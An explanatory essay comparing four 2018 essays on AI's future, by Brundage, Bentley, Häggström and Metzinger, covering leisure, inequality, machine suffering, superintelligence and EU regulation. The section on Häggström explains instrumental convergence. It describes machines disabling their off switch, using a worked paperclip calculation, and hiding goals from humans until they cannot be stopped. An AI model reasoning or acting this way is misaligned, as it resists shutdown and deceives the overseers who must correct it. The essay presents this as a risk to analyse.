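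Earlier hopes for leisure also came to little. *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (Brundage, 2015) discusses a 1930 essay in which the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted economic growth impressively well but wrongly expected working hours to fall dramatically. To explain why they didn't, Brundage cites Robert and Edward Skidelsky, who argue that people enjoy some work, face social and economic pressure to do it, and always want more than they have. In Keynes's century, employers needed human labour, so people who wanted more could earn it by working longer. If machines did everything better and more cheaply, most people couldn't do that, and they would have more leisure whether or not they were ready for it.

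AI was still some way from replacing whole jobs in 2026. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own work in February, and AI failed every task he gave it, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores. They think this is partly because tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, while real jobs also involve gathering context and using tools. These findings come from one unusual employer, whose staff do research and writing, so they don't show how many people elsewhere have lost work. They do suggest that the leisure society is still a question for the future, and that workers may lose particular tasks, or fail to find a first job, well before anyone arranges to share the gains.

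Brundage worried about this period himself. In 2024 he wrote that AI might, within years rather than decades, make early retirement at a high standard of living easily achievable, provided governments distributed the gains fairly. In the meantime, he was concerned about people who badly want work and can't get it. He also saw a growing gap between free and paid AI services and warned of a world of "cognitive haves and have-nots".

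Economists don't yet know whether AI will increase or reduce inequality. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, report that early studies of generative AI found larger productivity gains for less skilled workers. Computers, by contrast, had increased inequality between people with more and less education, although they reduced it between people of different cognitive ability. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, say that access to AI agents could widen divides or help close them. Brundage raised both possibilities in his 2015 paper, and thought much would depend on whether a few companies kept AI to themselves or made it cheap, open and easy for everyone to use.

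But these studies concern people who still work. A tool that helps a weak programmer write better code may raise their wage, but only while a company needs programmers. In a leisure society, most people would have no labour to sell and no way to strike, so their income would depend on what they owned and what the government chose to pay them. National governments might share the gains only at home. STOA (2020) described a future in which a few countries profit from AI and provide for their citizens while others fall behind. Brundage's physical argument gives no reason to think that abundance would spread by itself, and he relies on his political conditions to spread it.

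People also disagree about whether a life without work would be a good one. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) finds that the relationship between work and meaning varies greatly between workers and has changed over time, which weakens the common view that work gives life meaning. Many people would presumably be happy to give up dull jobs if they kept the income. In an openDemocracy interview, *Gains from AI could mean humans live for leisure some day*, Brundage advised young people in particular not to base too much of their identity on doing a job better than a machine. He said people could still make art in their free time even if AI did it better, and would probably never run out of new art forms and hobbies.

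That answer works well for games and art, which people often do for their own sake. It is less convincing for activities that matter because someone else needs them. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes Bostrom's idea of a "post-instrumental" world, where AI would be better than people even at looking after children. Brundage lists bringing up children among the pleasures of a leisure society, but a parent who knew a machine would do it better might feel selfish for insisting on it. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, wonders whether automation will bring an irreparable loss of value to human life. He quotes Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who replied that hunter-gatherers might have found our lives meaningless because we don't hunt. This is only partly reassuring, because people who gave up hunting found other work that their neighbours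 depended on.

Brundage has taken these doubts more seriously over time. In 2015 he mentioned the danger of a lazy and ignorant public kept quiet by entertainment, but said his paper had not discussed it. By 2024 he was warning that a naive move to a world without work could make civilisation stagnate. He still thought freeing people from having to work for a living was one of the strongest arguments for building advanced AI.

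The machines might also have interests. Some earlier societies gave a few people leisure by enslaving others, and Brundage wants an ethical alternative. He takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could have wellbeing, and he finds compelling the view that a mind should not count for less just because it is made of computer chips. He allows that the material might still affect what kind of consciousness is possible. One solution he suggests is to design systems that cannot suffer, even if they are conscious.

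It is hard to know whether a design has succeeded. Without a reliable test for suffering, people could build billions of systems that suffer while believing that they had built none. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives estimates of the number of digital minds in 2045 that range from about a thousand to more than 200 billion, depending on the assumptions, so nobody can be confident that the problem would be small. Metzinger, in his essay for the collection, is much more worried about artificial suffering than Brundage is. Brundage also mentions that AI systems might experience more wellbeing than humans can, and he thinks the universe is large enough for both to live well.

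### Space settlement and a new Renaissance

In his conclusion, Brundage combines the three benefits. Task expedition could speed up the technology for settling space, giving humanity enormous amounts of land and materials and exciting places to explore. Cheap goods and ways of improving human thinking would free people to make use of them, and he compares the result to a new Renaissance. Improved coordination would help keep the peace, because countries, and perhaps one day settlements on different planets, could use AI to negotiate agreements not to use it as a weapon.

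Brundage names several ways humanity could miss this future. People might not survive, and he notes that nuclear weapons already gave them the ability to destroy themselves without advanced AI. An authoritarian state might take control, or human culture might stagnate. Countries might also fight over who gains more from AI and lose sight of how much all of them could gain. Growth reduces that last danger only if governments care mainly about how well off their citizens are. If two governments each insist on being richer or stronger than the other, at least one will be dissatisfied even if AI makes both countries ten times richer.

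## How the other three essays answer the same question

For most of *Scaling Up Humanity*, Brundage assumes that people have solved the control problem. The other three authors write mainly about that assumption. Peter Bentley thinks there will never be a superintelligence to control, and Olle Häggström thinks that controlling one may be extremely hard. Thomas Metzinger wants the European Union to make rules before anyone knows how capable AI will become.

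### Bentley's three laws

In his essay, Bentley divides AI into reality and fiction. Real AI is software that recognises speech, detects bank fraud or reads number plates. He compares it to the gears and springs in a machine, where a broken spring may ruin the product but can't turn into a killer robot. He classes the superintelligence that wipes out humanity as fiction, and explains why with three "laws", which he describes as a simplified summary of decades of research.

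Bentley's first law is that intelligence grows only under challenge. Police software that reads number plates will never get cleverer, even if it can modify itself, unless somebody gives it harder problems and rewards it for solving them. Bentley concludes that no AI will develop beyond its makers' control. This is a reasonable argument against superintelligence arising by accident from a simple program. But AI companies deliberately give their systems harder problems, which is how intelligence grows according to Bentley's law.

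According to the second law, intelligence needs the right structure. A brain uses one arrangement of neurons to see and another to move muscles, so adding more neurons or faster computers is not enough. Häggström replied in his review of the collection that no serious thinker, not even Ray Kurzweil, believes computing power alone will produce superintelligence.

Bentley supports this law with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. It implies that no algorithm beats all others on every possible problem, and Bentley infers that each new problem needs its own algorithm. A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the last. Over all eight possible strings, the rules "repeat the second digit" and "switch to the other digit" are each right four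 times, and no other rule does better.

The result depends on counting every string equally. If the digits record whether it rained on three successive days, repeating the last digit works better, because wet days tend to follow wet days. Häggström objects that the theorem applies to a world without any structure, and the real world has plenty. He adds that the creationist William Dembski used the same theorem to make biological evolution look impossible.

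The theorem therefore leaves open how many tasks one method can handle in practice. Bentley's claim that no AI could use a single method for tasks as different as driving, washing dishes and planning investments was fair in 2018, but his explanation for it has not held up well. He argued that one method could not cover such different tasks at all. Developers now train a large language model largely by having one network predict the next piece of text, and people use that model for very different jobs. In 2026 the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, but they did much of the work with one method. Epoch's office tasks did not include the physical jobs on Bentley's list, such as washing dishes.

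Bentley's third law is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing. He imagines an AI that sorts objects by colour and can tell ten colours apart, so it has ten cases to get right. If it also distinguishes ten shades, it has 100. With 100 features of ten values each, the number of cases is:

10 × 10 × … × 10 (100 times) = 10¹⁰⁰

Nobody could test them all. Bentley thinks the amount of testing needed grows exponentially as AI improves and may put a practical limit on how intelligent a reliable system can become.

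Häggström answers that all engineers rely on partial testing. He invites Bentley to work out how many cases the developers of Microsoft Word would have had to check to test it fully. Bentley's own example of good practice also involves partial testing. By June 2016 Google had driven its autonomous cars almost 2.8 million kilometres, but this covered a negligible share of the situations a car could meet.

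Progress has not slowed in the way Bentley expected either. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a talk in Swedish on AI as humanity's most fateful issue, Häggström (2025) cites the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. That length rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months, and it has kept rising since. Developers did not test those systems exhaustively. The need for testing limits how far people can trust an AI system, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or selling one. Bentley quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who could not see why anyone would install such systems on a large scale without a lot of testing, but the development races that worry Brundage would be a reason to do so.

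Bentley's practical proposals are better than his laws. He wants safety certificates for each critical use of AI, repeated tests for systems that keep learning, and new driving tests for owners of self-driving cars. He fears that scare stories distract from this work and could cause deaths. He also fears that hype leads to heavy investment and bad regulation, followed by a collapse in funding when the technology disappoints.

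At the workshop, Bentley called it "entirely irrational to even conceive" that superintelligence would emerge. He argued mainly from experience that every new algorithm takes hard work, solves one problem and then stops improving. Häggström replied that the human brain already runs something more open-ended. He also cited AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that developers would probably report the same frustrations a year before a breakthrough. Häggström quotes Bentley's own remark that "we are terrible at predicting the future" against him, and the remark fits poorly with Bentley's certainty.

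Thorstad (2022) makes a more careful sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that people who expect self-improving AI to quickly become vastly more intelligent than humans rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Someone can accept this and still think superintelligence will arrive slowly.

### Häggström's two questions

Häggström at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction, because he regards both optimism and pessimism as distortions of the evidence. He then found a kind he could accept, and *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (Häggström, 2024) repeats its definition. A rational optimist in this sense has "an epistemically well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties", which means holding each belief only as strongly as the evidence supports. Such a person also accepts that the future is not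 fixed, and acts on the working assumption that what people do today may affect the chances of a good one. Häggström concedes that this assumption could be false, because the world may be too chaotic for anyone to foresee the effects of their actions.

His chapter for Bentley and colleagues covers mass unemployment and autonomous weapons before it turns to superintelligence. To assess that risk, he asks whether AI development will eventually produce a superintelligence and, if so, what it would be inclined to do. The risk is real only if a superintelligence will eventually be produced and might do something dangerous.

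On the first, Häggström argues that the human brain, as a product of evolution, is unlikely to be the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter. More intelligent arrangements should therefore be possible, and a computer could probably simulate one. He doesn't claim to know when, or whether, anyone will find the right program. He cites a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, with a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within the following thirty years. Because the answers varied so widely, he thinks a firm belief in any date would be reckless, and he warns against assuming that an uncertain event must be distant.

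His answer to the second question rests on what he calls Omohundro-Bostrom theory, after Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The theory has two parts. Under the orthogonality thesis, which Brundage also accepts, high intelligence can serve almost any final goal. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. These include staying switched on, acquiring computers and other resources, improving their own software and, if their goals conflict with human values, hiding this until people can no longer stop them.

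The logic of self-preservation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a machine would make a million paperclips if it kept running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before it makes any. Then:

expected output = 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000

If the machine can disable the switch by making 10,000 fewer paperclips, its expected output rises to 990,000. The same calculation applies if it makes vaccines or solar panels. The incentive to disable the switch therefore doesn't depend on anyone programming the machine to value its own survival.

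Häggström argues that a very intelligent machine built to make paperclips would keep that goal, however silly it seems to us, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If it considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and keep its old one. People would therefore have to give it acceptable goals before it became superintelligent. Häggström thinks this may take decades of research, so he wants the work to start even if superintelligence is decades away.

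The argument assumes a machine that plans ahead and tries to maximize whatever it aims for. A system with a modest goal, or one that puts obeying a shutdown order first, would reason differently. Häggström later examined four criticisms of the theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), including the possibility that objective moral truths exist and the fact that human motives are too messy to fit the theory. He found none of them conclusive, but concluded that the theory is tentative and needs firmer foundations.

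Another objection, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence is coming concerns general intelligence, while the claim that it could pursue any goal concerns only skill at reaching a given goal. They argued that a generally intelligent machine might also reflect on whether its goal is worth having. Häggström (2021) defends the original argument in reply. They disagree about whether reflection would change a machine's goals or only help it pursue them, and Häggström's paperclip example shows how reflection could help a machine pursue its goal without changing it.

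### The dispute with Pinker

Bentley denied that superintelligence would come, and Steven Pinker denied that it would be dangerous. Pinker wrote no essay for the collection, so his argument comes largely from Häggström's report on the workshop. Pinker thought that people already had nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might make them give up on the future. Häggström replied that if the danger is imaginary, people can ignore it without needing Pinker's argument. If it is real, he said, Pinker was recommending silence about something that might kill everyone. If nobody knows whether it is real, Häggström thought that Pinker, as an admirer of the Enlightenment, should want an open discussion.

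Pinker also pointed out that the millennium bug, a fault in how older software stored dates, had not caused the predicted catastrophe. Häggström compared this argument to those of people who deny climate change. The example is weak evidence, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the fault.

Their main disagreement was about goals. Pinker asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build a machine that put its own survival above everything else. Häggström was annoyed, because he had just explained that such a drive could arise without anyone intending it. Pinker's advice not to build such systems is sensible, but following it requires solving the control problem. Pinker also suggested that people were imagining superintelligence with an aggressive male psychology, and that it might equally turn out compassionate. Häggström thought the distinction between aggressive and compassionate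 psychologies had almost nothing to do with machines.

On military AI, Pinker argued that only a madman would build a swarm of robots to hunt people by facial recognition, and that lone madmen can't do modern engineering. In his essay, Häggström answers with the Manhattan Project, in which a large, well-organised team built the atomic bomb. Pinker kept debating the subject, including with the AI researcher Stuart Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast.

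Häggström has since come to partly share Pinker's worry about demoralising people. In his 2024 post, he distinguishes pessimism about solving the control problem from pessimism about whether people can agree not to build a dangerous AI. He thinks the second is much more harmful, because a developer who expects rivals to press on has less reason to hold back, so the belief helps make itself true. But he has also become more worried about the risk itself. In his 2025 talk, he takes seriously the view that superintelligence could be only years away, finds no convincing plan for controlling it, and calls for an emergency brake on the most powerful systems.

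### Metzinger's charter

Metzinger says little about how likely any of these futures is. His chapter for Bentley and colleagues proposes a global AI charter of safety standards that would bind every country doing the relevant research. The EU would begin with its own charter. He fears that otherwise a few people in large companies and armed forces will decide which values guide AI. *Fifteen Recommendations* (Metzinger, 2018) lists the chapter's proposals more briefly.

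| Problem | Recommendations to the EU |
|---|---|
| Race to the bottom in safety standards | 1. Draw up a European AI charter. 2. Lead work on a global one. 3. Invest in international cooperation and reduce mistrust. |
| AI arms race | 4. Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons in the EU and seek international agreements. 5. Fund research on how much autonomy is acceptable in purely defensive systems. 6. Start a major diplomatic initiative to prevent an arms race. |
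| Artificial consciousness | 7. Ban research that aims at creating it or risks doing so, and seek international agreements. 8. Fund research on consciousness and suffering. 9. Fund research on the ethics of machines that might have them. |
| Threats to social cohesion | 10. Share the gains from AI fairly. 11. Study a basic income or negative income tax. 12. Study well-timed retraining for people whose jobs are at risk. |
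| Research ethics | 13. Add a code of conduct for researchers to the charter. 14. Train ethicists who specialise in AI. |
| Slow governance | 15. Develop institutions that can respond and enforce new rules much faster. |

The race to the bottom works like tax avoidance. If one country requires expensive safety measures, a company can move its laboratory to a country that doesn't, so governments that want the laboratory have a reason to relax their rules. A charter could prevent this only if every country that matters signed it. Metzinger admits that existing incentives make this very unlikely, and he considers the race to the bottom the problem people have the least chance of solving.

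His most unusual proposal concerns artificial consciousness. A conscious machine might suffer, and nobody in politics would represent it. The scalability that Brundage values in AI would also let people copy a suffering machine many times.

A ban would be difficult to write because scientists don't agree on which systems could be conscious. This makes research that merely risks creating a conscious machine harder to identify than research that openly tries to build one. If consciousness tends to come with general intelligence, recommendation 7 might cover a large part of AI research. The ban might also cover some of the studies that recommendation 8 would fund, such as building computer models of consciousness. Still, Metzinger thinks AI researchers could in principle stop voluntarily, as influenza researchers did when they paused experiments that made viruses more dangerous.

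The last recommendation addresses what he calls the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than governments can make rules. He takes up an idea from Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who study the governance of new technologies. They propose a coordinating committee for each fast-moving technology to collect information, give early warnings and help public bodies work together. Each committee would have influence only if companies, scientists and officials all trusted it.

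Metzinger joined the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. In a German newspaper, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", although he thought them the best in the world on the subject. Häggström, who worked with him on some passages that the final text omitted, quotes this verdict. Metzinger complained that the group had removed the substance on long-term risks, and that industry promotes ethical debate to delay regulation. He later called for a worldwide ban, lasting until 2050, on research that risks artificial consciousness. The EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, but it exempts systems built solely for military use or scientific research. It therefore leaves out the bans Metzinger wanted on research into autonomous weapons and artificial consciousness.

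### Where the four authors disagree

| | Bentley | Brundage | Häggström | Metzinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is general AI possible? | He rules out superintelligence and sees no single route to general AI | Yes, and likely at some point | Yes in principle, at an unknown date | He treats it as possible enough to prepare for |
| Main danger | Unsafe products, and scare stories that distract from them | Loss of control, development races and concentrated power | A superintelligence with the wrong goals | Races between countries and companies, and artificial suffering |
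| Who should act? | Engineers and safety regulators | He does not say in 2018 | Researchers on AI goals, with open public debate | The EU first, then all countries |
| Machines that might suffer | Not discussed | Design them so that they can't | Not discussed | Ban research that risks creating them |

Brundage doesn't disagree with Häggström about the risk. He draws on the same book by Bostrom, and solving the control problem is one of his conditions for optimism. Häggström sees hardly any limit except the laws of physics to the good that AI could do. They differ in emphasis, since Brundage gives the control problem one paragraph and Häggström gives it most of his essay.

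Metzinger starts from problems that Brundage only lists. Brundage wants to avoid development races, and Metzinger proposes common safety standards to remove the advantage of cutting corners. Brundage worries about concentrated wealth and power, and Metzinger wants governments to turn much of AI into a common good and share the proceeds. These proposals make Brundage's conditions look clearer, but Metzinger doubts that governments will do all this, which makes the conditions look harder to meet.

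Only Bentley's view is incompatible with Brundage's. If Bentley is right about general AI, neither the leisure society nor the largest danger will come about. He still expects AI to make people healthier and happier and to create new jobs, but this is a much more modest forecast than Brundage's.

Brundage and Metzinger disagree about how safely people can study machine suffering. To build a mind that can't suffer, engineers would need to know which features of a system cause suffering. Brundage hopes they will learn this as people come to understand consciousness better. Metzinger wants that research too, but fears that some experiments could create the suffering they are meant to prevent. Brundage's approach is safe only if engineers learn what causes suffering before anyone builds a machine that can suffer. For Metzinger's to be safe, other countries must join the ban, since the research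 could otherwise move abroad.

### How readers received the collection

Pinker endorsed all four essays, but a few days after publication he "especially" recommended Bentley's on Twitter and mentioned that he made similar arguments in his book *Enlightenment Now*. Häggström found this astonishing and wondered whether Pinker liked the conclusion so much that he would accept any argument for it.

Häggström's review was the most detailed early response. He judged the essays by Brundage and Metzinger to be of very high quality, declined out of modesty to rate his own, and called Bentley's "abysmally bad". Bentley had irritated him in person, and this affected the review. For instance, Häggström suggested that Bentley was simply offended by criticism of his profession, which has no bearing on whether Bentley is right. But Häggström's replies about the No Free Lunch theorem and partial testing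 are sound.

Members of the Parliament who read the collection from the beginning encountered Bentley's view first. María Teresa Giménez Barbat's foreword repeats his claim that the existential threat from AI is a myth. His essay is the first of the four, and Häggström's answer begins fifteen pages later.
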